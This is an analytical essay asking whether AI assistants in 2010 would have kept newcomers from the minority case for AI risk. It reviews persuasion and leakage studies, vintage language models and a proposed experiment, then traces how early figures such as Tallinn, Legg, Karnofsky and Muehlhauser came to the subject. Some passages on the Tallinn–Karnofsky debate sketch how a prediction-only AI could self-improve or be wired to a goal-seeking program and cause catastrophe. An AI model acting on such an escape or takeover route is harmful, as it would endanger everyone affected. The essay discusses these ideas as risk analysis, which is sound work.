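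Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical vote, that was a shift of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21. One reason for the smaller effect is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the eight-week group's conversations, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. In that group, 40% of people never saw basic income mentioned.

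So assistants in the replay probably wouldn't have turned the wider public against the minority through asides in unrelated conversations. Superintelligence would have come up even less often than basic income. But the newcomer asked about it directly, so the single open conversation is a better comparison. Even that probably overstates the effect of a short, neutral answer, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue and measured opinions immediately afterwards. In another part of the project, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

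These studies measure what people think, but premise 2 is about what they do next. A newcomer could read an answer, keep the same opinion, and still not want to read fifty blog posts. One who got an excellent summary of the minority case might also stop there, because reading more seemed unnecessary. That person would at least know the argument, but would be no more likely to meet the people working on it.

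### A few readers out of ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 newcomers look into the subject in 2010. All the numbers in this example are invented. With open access, 30% open one of the minority's pages, and 5% of those read on. Of those who read on, 2%, or three people, eventually change their work because of it.

Suppose an assistant cuts the share who open a page from 30% to 6%. If it discourages everyone equally, each of the three people who would have changed their work has a one-in-five chance of still opening a page. The expected number who change their work then falls from three to 0.6, and the chance that none of them do is about 51%.

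But the eventual converts are probably unusually stubborn. If each of the three has an 80% chance of opening the pages despite the assistant, an average of 2.4 will open them, and the chance that none will is less than 1%.

| | Open a page | Read on | Change their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 3,000 | 150 | 3 |
| Assistant discourages everyone equally | 600 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Assistant discourages eventual converts much less | about 600 | about 32 | 2.4 |

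Even a large, randomised and perfectly accurate study of click rates would find the same 6% in both versions of the replay, so it would give almost no evidence of whether the three people who mattered had reached the minority's own writing. Measuring average effects on opinion has the same limitation, because an answer that reassures most newcomers may only annoy a stubborn one.

There is some evidence that people differ this much. In the statistical model that Chapekis and colleagues fitted to the Pew data, an AI summary roughly halved the odds of a click on a search result, though the effect was smaller for longer queries. Someone one standard deviation more inclined to click than average had about five times the average person's odds, so they would still have been more likely to click with a summary than the average person without one. In Agarwal and Sen's study, a third group had their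 searches sent to Google's conversational AI Mode instead of the usual results page. Many of them dropped out, and some installed another extension to get their links back.

People who click a lot aren't necessarily people who change careers. Some may only be comparing prices. People may also become persistent only after they become interested. The LessWrong user who found "Creating Friendly AI" was only looking for a distraction from the economy. An assistant could have provided one in three paragraphs, and that user might never have learned that there was a subject to pursue. If most converts arrived like that, the true figure could be much closer to 0.6 than to 2.4. First-hand accounts of how people came to the subject are better evidence on this than any click rate.

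If one of the three converts would have paid the Singularity Institute's rent, losing that person could matter more than losing the other two.

Average effects are more informative about the minority's audience, since most readers never change their work. In both versions of the replay, the number who read on falls from 150 to about 30. LessWrong depended on its members to write posts, find mistakes and answer each other's objections. With a fifth of the readers, the site might have been too quiet to keep even the determined newcomers who found it.

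## Testing the answer with models trained only on old text

The most direct test of the first premise would put the newcomer's question to an assistant trained only on text from 2010 or earlier. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), asked 241 current models how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

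An estimate of 10% is very different from the consensus dismissal of the risk. But current models were trained on what people wrote about the risk after 2010, and Kauk's question mentions extinction, which the newcomer's doesn't.

### Why a current assistant can't pretend that it is 2010

It would be easier to tell a current assistant to answer as if it were 2010, and it would probably avoid mentioning ChatGPT. But thousands of people were blogging about unusual ideas in 2010, and the assistant could give Yudkowsky's more weight because its training data shows that they turned out to matter. Its answer could therefore contain only facts known in 2010 and still be one that no assistant in 2010 would have given.

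*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests how well three models follow an instruction to forget everything after a given date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president. It worked only about 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to forget everything after 2018 should say the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that postponed them. The newcomer's question is more like the Olympics question, because it doesn't mention any later event.

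Forecasting gives a stricter test, since a model that fully ignored an outcome in its training text would be no better at predicting it than a model trained without it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models several hundred questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. The models did better on questions whose outcomes were in their training text, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage, or 33% on politics and geopolitics. To check whether the other questions were simply harder, the researchers used a set of questions from late 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training covered that period clearly beat GPT-5.1, whose training didn't, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

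The leak rarely showed in the models' written reasoning, about 98% of which contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. So a researcher can't validate an answer from a model pretending it's 2010 by checking the answer for anachronisms.

Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact before answering. On a selection of the same indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from about 51% to 66%, but the best result for any of the three models they tested was 71%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its rate to 25%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought in later events.

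Retraining a modern model on old text doesn't solve the problem either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, retrained GPT-4o-mini on passages from 1905 to 1914. Experts asked to pick the genuine period passage out of four chose it 56% of the time and the retrained model's passage 30% of the time, so the imitation was good but detectable. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, took a model trained on text up to 2022 and trained it on another billion tokens (words or parts of words) from earlier years. It still gave the names of future national leaders much higher probabilities than a model never trained on text about them did.

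### Models that have never read the future

A vintage model avoids the problem because its training text stops at a chosen date. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans set out the idea in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. For example, researchers could train a model on text up to 1989 and see whether it could reinvent the web or quantum computing. Evans warned that a model might need 50 trillion words and that training a leading one could cost more than $200 million. To save money, a developer could train one model on text up to the earliest date, then continue training copies of it on text from later years.

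Evans thought the shortage of old forum posts and casual web pages might not matter much, because forecasting and invention depend more on scientific papers and statistics. But it would matter a great deal for machine superintelligence in 2010, because the minority wrote mostly on blogs.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described Talkie in *Introducing talkie* in April 2026, when it was the largest vintage model its developers knew of. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on English text published before 1931. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) described in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained mostly on library books.

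The simplest way to check a cutoff is to ask about later events. An early version of Talkie failed this check by naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Developers can also measure the probability a model assigns to the words in descriptions of dated events. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that TypewriterLM's probabilities fell for events after its cutoff, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat.

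These checks can miss small leaks. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, describes a first attempt at a classical Chinese model whose training text was supposed to stop at 1840. The software dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, so it assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu rebuilt the collection, but an audit still found later material that every test on the finished model had missed. Catalogue dates can also miss modern material. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found 13 scans from a collection of modern editions among supposedly pre-1919 Polish texts, and the date field had flagged none of them.

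A model trained only on text up to 2010 would need especially careful checks for later text in its training data. So few people had written about machine superintelligence by 2010 that a handful of stray pages about Bostrom's 2014 book could noticeably change its answer.

The models with training cutoffs closest to 2010 come mostly from finance, where researchers want to test predictions about past share prices using models that weren't trained on text from after the prediction date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT much as Evans suggested, by training a model on text up to 1999 and then continuing one year at a time. Drinkall and colleagues instead trained each of their TiMaGPT models separately. Two newer families start with 2013 cutoffs: *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and PIT, from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language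 Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026).

| Model or family | Text stops at the end of | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, mostly from books |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | About 1.5 billion | About 70 billion tokens by 2024, from the web, news and science |
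| TiMaGPT | Each year from 2011 to 2022 | 117 million | 2.5 billion tokens per model, from news and Wikipedia |
| DatedGPT | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model, from the web |
| PIT | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | Up to 4 billion | Up to 1 trillion tokens, from the web |

Only ChronoGPT has a version whose training text ends in 2010, and that version can chat. In a second paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), its developers post-trained the yearly models to follow instructions and then checked whether later information had leaked into them. When completing a list of presidents, the 2010 version correctly gave Barack Obama for 2009 and wrongly gave Bill Gates for 2021 and 2025.

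It is a very weak assistant. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of a small 2024 chat model only 16.21% of the time. Yan and colleagues gave several of these model families MMLU, an exam with four-option questions on academic subjects, where guessing would score about 25%. The 2024 version of ChronoGPT scored 24.8%, and the DatedGPT and PIT models did slightly worse. ChronoGPT's developers also added a large general web crawl only from 2013 onward, so the 2010 version may have been trained on few blogs.

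The 2010 version of ChronoGPT might leave out the minority case because it had learned very little about anything, and any warning it gave about a danger might be made up. DatedGPT's 2024 version made up an answer when asked about Claude Code, a product newer than its training text.

Larger models of this kind may exist. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) mentions a commercial family of models for testing trading strategies, the largest with more than 500 billion parameters. A model like that with a 2010 cutoff would be a much better candidate than any in the table.

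### Post-training with a modern judge

A model that has read nothing written after 2010 still has to learn how to be an assistant, and nobody in 2010 had written examples of how one should talk. Talkie's developers faced the same problem and tried to avoid modern chat transcripts. They started with questions and answers built from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they trained Talkie to favour the replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged to be better, and Sonnet's average rating of its replies rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of Talkie answered in listicles, a style it can't have learned from the old books.

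The replay needs some of this influence because the test should measure, among other things, the effects of short answers, a balanced tone and a habit of siding with recognised experts.

But a modern judge has also learned modern opinions about AI risk. Given two answers to the newcomer's question, it might prefer the one that explained the danger, when a typical annotator in 2010 would have preferred the other. The test would then partly measure the reputation of AI risk in 2026. The bias could also go the other way if the judge had learned to avoid alarming people.

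Excluding AI, human extinction and predictions about technology from post-training would probably remove most of this confound. The model could still pick up the judge's general habits, such as mentioning dissenters, and apply them to questions about superintelligence. That is acceptable, because current assistants pick up their habits in much the same way.

TypewriterLM and DatedGPT were trained another way. Each training answer could use only words from a period document, plus common function words such as "the" and "and". Modern models still helped write and select the examples, but this rule left them little room to add later ideas. The drawback is that a model trained this way may sound more like an encyclopedia than like ChatGPT. Each method has flaws, so the experiment should use both and compare the answers.

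### An experiment someone could run

The main model's training text should end on 31 December 2010. This cutoff includes the AAAI report, Russell and Norvig's textbook and the minority's main papers. A control model's text should end on 31 December 1999, before the Singularity Institute existed.

The control is necessary because a model can give answers that seem to come from text it has never read. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models whether American economic growth had been above 2% in particular quarters. Models that couldn't have seen the answers scored as high as 0.64 on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5, because they had learned general patterns about dates and periods. Similarly, a model from 1999 might warn of dangerous machines because it was trained on Vinge's essay and science fiction. The difference between its answers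 and the later model's would be better evidence of what the next eleven years of writing added than the later model's answers alone.

The model's size is the main expense. Levine and colleagues estimate that well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which seems a reasonable minimum here. Drinkall and colleagues cite a rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on one A100 chip. Computation grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so a 2010 model of that size would need about 385 times as much, or 770,000 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, training would cost about $1.5 million.

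Getting the text may be harder than paying for the chips, because most text from 2010 is still under copyright. Talkie's developers stopped at 1930 because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Meanwhile, anyone can download ChronoGPT's 2010 version and use it to try out the questions and the scoring.

Before the main test, the researchers should ask the model directly about I. J. Good, the AAAI panel and Yudkowsky, and about other unusual ideas of the time, such as cryonics. If it can't describe them, its failure to mention the minority case would be weak evidence of how an assistant in 2010 would have answered, and the researchers should end the experiment.

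**Search.** Each post-trained version should run both with and without search. The searchable archive should contain only pages saved before the cutoff, because the current copy of a 2008 blog post may include comments from 2015. For Wikipedia, Drinkall and colleagues have already reconstructed every article as it stood on 31 December of each year from 2004. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) notes that search is a second source of later knowledge, and that the models used to match questions with documents can carry it too. A modern one might rank LessWrong highly because it had learned from later text that LessWrong matters. Ranking pages by matching words and counting the links that existed in 2010 would be cruder but less likely to bring in later knowledge.

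Twelve opening questions would be enough. Four should be neutral, such as "Could machines become smarter than us, and would that be dangerous?" Four should sound worried and four amused, to test for sycophancy. None should mention Bostrom, Yudkowsky or extinction. The researchers should ask each question 50 times in each of the four settings (two kinds of post-training, with and without search), because answers vary by chance. This makes 2,400 conversations. After the first answer, every conversation should continue with the same follow-up questions: who disagrees, what their best argument is, how the experts reply, and where to read more.

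Two people should score every answer without knowing which version wrote it, and a third should settle disagreements. Answers should get no credit for naming invented people or publications.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the minority case named? | No | Only as "some people" or "futurists" | Yes, with a real person, organisation or text |
| Is it argued? | No | The conclusion appears without a reason | At least one reason appears, such as a goal that conflicts with human survival |
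| Is it sourced? | No | With someone else's account, such as a news article | With the minority's own writing |
| Is it dismissed? | No | The answer reports that experts doubt it | The answer tells the reader there is little to fear |

The same people should score what a searcher in 2010 would have found. Few of Google's results pages from that year are likely to survive, so the researchers would have to rebuild them by running the twelve questions through the frozen archive. The scorers should rate the titles and extracts of the first ten results, then the three highest-ranked pages, and then the Wikipedia article on the singularity as it stood at the end of 2010. If the search results contained no names either, a newcomer would have lost little by asking an assistant that gave none.

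### Which results would count

The researchers should set the thresholds before they see any answers. Any choice is somewhat arbitrary, but these seem fair for first answers to the neutral questions. The results would strongly support Premise 1 if, with both kinds of post-training, fewer than one answer in five gives a reason for worry and more than half report or endorse the experts' doubts. The results would count strongly against it if more than half of the answers name someone from the minority and give at least one of their reasons. Results in between would suggest that many newcomers would have met a thin version of the case for worry.

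If the version with the modern judge explained the minority case and the version built from period documents didn't, the judge's opinions might have influenced the first version's answer. The researchers could check by repeating the post-training with a vintage model as the judge, as Talkie's developers hope to do eventually.

The follow-up questions matter most for newcomers who keep asking. If the models' first answers were dismissive, but they reliably named Bostrom and Yudkowsky and summarized their argument fairly when asked "who disagrees?", premise 1 would hold only for people who asked once. If questions in a worried tone got alarming answers and questions in an amused tone got jokes, sycophancy would explain the answers better than deference to experts.

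The model might also give the newcomer several optimistic paragraphs about Ray Kurzweil's predictions instead of the minority case or the dismissal. Premise 1 would then be half wrong, because the newcomer wouldn't have heard that experts saw little to fear. But they wouldn't have heard the case for worry either, and they might have looked up Kurzweil next.

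## Early converts and funders who arrived through online writing

A vintage model could show what an assistant would have told a newcomer about AI risk, but not whether a particular donor or researcher would have missed the subject. The best evidence about that, and therefore about the third premise, is what those people have said about how they came to the subject.

Several of the most important early figures had already read the work of the minority worried about AI risk by 2010, so if the question is taken literally, AI assistants would not have changed what they did. But the argument doesn't depend on that year. It seems fairer to also ask what would have happened if each person had had an assistant when they first came across the subject, and it could draw only on what people had written by then.

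### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn sold his shares in Skype when eBay bought the company in 2005, and was looking for something else to do. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* says that in 2007 he found "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Yudkowsky that mixed computer code and quantum physics with quotations from *Calvin and Hobbes*. It predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. Tallinn found that Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand other pieces, many of them on Overcoming Bias, mixed in with Hanson's. So he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's pieces, put them in order and format them for his iPhone, and spent most of a year reading them.

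Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky to say he agreed that it was important to prepare for AI that surpasses human intelligence. They met at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000.

On Edge, a website where scientists and technologists discuss their ideas, Tallinn dates this slightly differently. He recalls reading Yudkowsky in 2009, during a lawsuit that kept him from his usual work at Skype. He may have found the first essay in 2007 and still been reading two years later, or one of the dates may be wrong. Either way, he had read Yudkowsky and met him before 2010.

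Tallinn seems to have been looking for something important to work on, rather than asking about AI, when he found the essay. If he had asked an AI assistant in 2007 what a programmer with money and free time should do for the world, it would probably have suggested malaria, clean energy or computers for schools. Machine superintelligence wouldn't have come up, so the assistant wouldn't have needed to dismiss it. The AAAI panel hadn't met yet, so there was no official scepticism to report.

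Even an AI assistant that explained the minority view on AI risk well might not have sent Tallinn to that essay. Yudkowsky wrote it in 1996, as a teenager who wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, and later marked it as obsolete. It was a poor guide to the minority view, but it was strange and funny enough to make Tallinn look for more.

Tallinn could have heard the argument elsewhere, but probably not from colleagues. He said in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He might have seen press coverage of the AAAI panel in 2009, and someone with his interests would very likely have read Bostrom's book if it had still come out in 2014. That would have been about five years after he met Yudkowsky, which is the cutoff between a modest delay and a long one. His case therefore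 counts as "depended", but only narrowly, and only if he had an AI assistant before 2010.

Tallinn's reading led him to fund work on AI risk. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with an initial outlay of nearly $200,000. He later helped found the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads. By 2018, according to Popular Science, he had given more than $600,000 to MIRI and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute, and was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety.

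Tallinn's reputation may have helped more than his money. He told Edge that he put the arguments in his own words and used his credibility to get people to listen. One of them was the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre with him. Price had heard the arguments many times, but he began to take them seriously when he met someone with a practical record in software who believed them. The third founder, the astronomer Martin Rees, had already written a book about existential risks.

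Although Price didn't need to read Yudkowsky's blog posts himself, he depended on Tallinn having read them. This makes it hard to count personal contact as an alternative to online reading. If Tallinn had never found the essay, Price might have kept hearing the arguments without acting on them.

The institute would probably have survived without Tallinn. Peter Thiel's foundation had given it $1.6 million by 2018, well over twice Tallinn's total, and in May 2011 Tallinn thought the institute had enough money for what it was doing. The Cambridge centre would more plausibly have been lost without him, because it depended on his money, his introductions and his ability to make the subject sound less eccentric to academics.

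### DeepMind's founders and Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. This was an odd way to spread concern about AGI, and the minority who were already concerned had mixed feelings about it. But Legg was one of the few AI researchers then who took the danger seriously, and he went on to lead the company's technical work on AGI safety.

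Legg's interest in AGI started with Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He told TIME that he first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading it, while he was working as a software engineer. He took the estimate seriously enough to go back to university, and began a doctorate on AI in Switzerland in 2003. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a post on his blog, Legg wrote that he had spent the previous ten years predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After trying to state his beliefs more carefully, he put the average of his forecast at 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

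Forecasting advanced AI does not require worrying about it, and Kurzweil was mostly cheerful about the future. It is less clear where Legg first met the argument that AI is dangerous. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, who knew the Singularity Institute's ideas well enough to write a long criticism of them, so Legg could easily have picked up the argument at work. His doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk that Legg gave to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London that October. In the last of his 43 slides, Legg set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

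By 2011 Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered diseases, but he disagreed with the institute about what to do. He thought abstract work on safety would be very shaky until people understood more concretely how AGI would work.

This report classifies Legg as "independent". Books would still have been available if people had had AI assistants in 2010, and anyone who wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines would sooner or later have met the argument that they are dangerous. The classification is somewhat uncertain, because a blog or mailing list might have made him worry about his forecast earlier than his colleagues would have.

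DeepMind also needed money, and in 2010 few investors wanted to fund AGI. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. He spoke there in August 2010 on "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", but his real aim was to get a minute with Thiel, who funded the event. Most of Hodson's sources were anonymous and Hassabis declined to be interviewed, so this account of his motives is second-hand.

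According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which retells a *New York Times* story, Hassabis won Thiel over at a party at Thiel's home. He talked about how the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. The stories are compatible if the conference led to the party. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside the range of respectable ideas.

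Other investors might have been hard to find. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the company was so contrarian. He had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Without the Summit, DeepMind might have started a year or two later or with much less money.

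But the Summit was a conference, and the replay doesn't remove conferences. Thiel had been supporting the institute since at least 2006, and Hassabis was looking for Thiel rather than for an argument about AI risk. DeepMind's first big investment probably did depend on the minority having an institution that Thiel liked, but they already had one by 2010. So the verdict for this step is also "independent".

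Thiel isn't a clear example of a convert either. At the 2009 Summit he said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline. A donor can pay for an organisation's conference without sharing its worries, so Thiel's money is probably better evidence that the minority's writing interested people than that it persuaded them.

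The founders' concern had at least one early consequence. Before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the two companies signed an agreement that would put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board, according to a person who told Hodson about the deal. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, as Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* notes, though his fund invested after the first round and ended up with only about 1% of the company.

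### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky fits premise 3 less well, because he read the minority's work, argued with them at length, and wasn't convinced. Online readers did press him on the question, though. In May 2012, as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, explaining that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute. He didn't plan to recommend it, but so many of GiveWell's followers were interested that he thought he should say why.

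He had been discussing it for some time by then. In a phone call with Tallinn in May 2011, he questioned whether anyone could usefully work on the problem so early, and compared doing so to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and said this made him think like someone with a terminal disease. Tallinn would rather try something than do nothing, even if the timing was wrong.

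Dario Amodei, the third person on the call, had more basic doubts. He thought the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. When Tallinn compared the situation to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off.

Amodei, who mattered a great deal later, had heard the minority case by 2011 from someone who had learned it from Yudkowsky's essays. It didn't persuade him at the time. In the replay he might have heard it a few years later from someone else. It's hard to say what difference that would have made, because the reasons he gave in 2026 for wanting a slowdown were all recent.

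Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email, which Karnofsky thought worked better than talking. They disagreed mainly about whether a very powerful AI has to act in the world. Karnofsky imagined a program that only makes predictions. Given data and a possible action, it would print what was likely to happen. He pointed out that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code, and thought the same might happen with prediction. He compared such a program to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

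Tallinn hadn't considered this and took a day to reply. He thought there were three possibilities:

- The program can't predict what changes to its own code would do. Then it isn't really more powerful than its creators.
- It can predict this, and it makes the changes. That is the intelligence explosion the institute was worried about.
- It could improve itself but doesn't. This is unstable, because anyone could connect it to a very simple second program with a goal. The second program might keep asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it.

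Karnofsky agreed that the program in the last case would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried that someone would use it to take over the world, and he thought research on friendliness wouldn't help much with that. Tallinn conceded the point but replied that the research might still help people build a friendly AI first. He also thought self-improvement was the more likely route to superintelligence, because it would be easier to start the process and let the program do the rest.

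Karnofsky doubted this. A program could in theory teach itself chess, where the rules are fully known, but the real world has no such rules. Even in chess, the best programs had come from people writing good algorithms. (DeepMind later built a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone and became the strongest player ever after nine hours, as Hodson reports. That doesn't settle the argument about the real world.)

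In his 2012 post, Karnofsky mainly objected that even an AI designed to be friendly would be extremely dangerous, that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents, and that its scenario depended on far more conditions than its supporters realised. He also doubted that its staff had the accomplishments one would expect of people with such an ambitious goal. To their credit, LessWrong's readers made the post one of the most popular in the site's history.

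The organisation that became Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, and under Karnofsky it made AI safety a focus area in 2016. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year and another $3.75 million the next. Karnofsky explained his change of mind in a 2016 essay. When he first came across the idea in 2007, he was bothered most that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that the experts had good reasons for their lack of concern but hadn't bothered to explain them. He dropped that guess after getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how people received Bostrom's book.

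This is very close to the reasoning of a newcomer reassured by an assistant. Karnofsky learned of the question from the minority's writing, but that writing didn't settle it for him. He had open access, years to think, and patient opponents, and he still gave the experts' lack of concern a lot of weight. He changed his mind when that lack of concern turned out to have less basis than he had assumed.

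The verdict is "hastened", with low confidence. The later funding might have happened without any posts on LessWrong, as long as some AI researchers became worried and Karnofsky heard about it. But he would have started thinking about the subject later and with less practice. If readers had been much less interested, GiveWell might have set the institute aside as one more charity outside its area, and it's hard to know when GiveWell would have reconsidered it.

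### Readers of LessWrong who joined the field

Luke Muehlhauser most resembles the newcomer in this thought experiment. He was writing a blog about atheism when he became interested in the psychology of rationality. In his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that this interest led him to LessWrong around mid-2010, where he first encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion. By the end of 2011 he was the Singularity Institute's executive director. When Karnofsky sent him a draft of the 2012 critique, Muehlhauser accepted much of its criticism of the institute's past competence. He later moved to Open Philanthropy and worked on its AI grants.

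If Muehlhauser had asked the device about rationality, it would probably have told him about Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who did the best-known research on mistakes in human judgement. That would have been a good answer, with no reason to mention AI and little reason to mention LessWrong. Unlike Tallinn, he arrived late enough to be affected even if the replay starts strictly in 2010. He might have found the site anyway, since atheist bloggers and LessWrong's members read each other's work, but under the replay's assumptions such links bring in few people. "Depended" seems right for him.

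Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, told a similar story on LessWrong in January 2014. He had wanted since his teens to improve how societies organise themselves, but reading LessWrong convinced him that AI was more urgent. He joined MIRI in 2014 and became its executive director in 2015. LessWrong probably hastened his concern about AI, because he arrived only shortly before Bostrom's book and would have been one of its more likely readers.

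One weakness of these accounts is that people who changed their lives because of a website tend to give it a large part in the story, and they often write for others who like it. The accounts also don't show that the institute couldn't have found another director. But none of these people started by asking whether machines could become dangerous, and neither did Tallinn or the LessWrong user who came across "Creating Friendly AI".

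Premise 1, which is about what an assistant says when someone asks about machine superintelligence, therefore matters less for these converts. They were asking about something else, so they would have missed the subject even if the assistant's answer to that question was excellent. To find it, they needed to wander from one page to another. The verdicts of "depended" therefore rest heavily on the assumption that people with the device browse much less. If they browse as much as before, Tallinn and Muehlhauser could have arrived more or less as they did.

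### What a survey of later arrivals adds

A survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020 is the closest thing to a count of how many people took each route, which a handful of stories can't show. It covered people who were doing, or were interested in doing, work to improve the long-term future. This was often work on AI risk, dangerous diseases, or expanding effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

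Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers to suggest people whose careers seemed especially promising, and 217 of the 242 people it invited completed the survey. They each received $200 for answering questions that took about three hours.

Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, read each person's account of how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as LessWrong's writing on rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. In 79 of the 217 cases (36%), a friend, partner, relative or other personal contact was involved in some way. For about 26%, the contact was central to the experience. School and university classes accounted for 4%, and podcasts for about 2%.

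Rose's method of assigning credit bears on the difference between 36% and 26%. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction by Yudkowsky, to someone who loved it and ended up on LessWrong, Rose credited the story and not the friend. Rose reasoned that almost anyone could have made the recommendation, but only that story could have had that effect. Rose also wondered whether this distinction was a good idea. For the replay, such a recommendation counts as a surviving route, because friends still talk and a person who knows the title can find the story.

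Only some of the other 64% arrived through online reading. Others went to a class or a student group meeting, or read a book, and some accounts were too vague to classify. Four respondents said they found 80,000 Hours, a career advice website, by searching for careers that do good. An assistant would have replaced that kind of search.

First encounters are only part of the story, since someone can hear of an idea and ignore it for years. The survey also asked what had most increased the good that people expected to do in their careers. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, divides the credit in two ways, and the shares are approximate:

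| Kind of influence | Without counting individual people | Counting conversations and other direct contact with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Books, blog posts and other works | 20–30% | 15% |
| Groups and discussion sites | 10–20% | 10% |
| Individual people | | 30% |

By this measure, direct contact with people mattered about twice as much as everything they had read. That is some evidence against premise 3, at least for later arrivals. But the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the strongest influences on the list, comparable to whole organisations. People can also give a conversation more credit than an essay because the conversation came later and led to a job, even when they would never have had it without the essay.

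Applying any of this to 2010 requires a lot of care. The median year of first encounter was 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences people reported took effect between 2015 and 2018. Far fewer people worried about machine superintelligence in 2010, so someone then was much less likely to know one of them. The respondents' first encounter might also have been with Peter Singer's arguments about poverty rather than with anything about AI.

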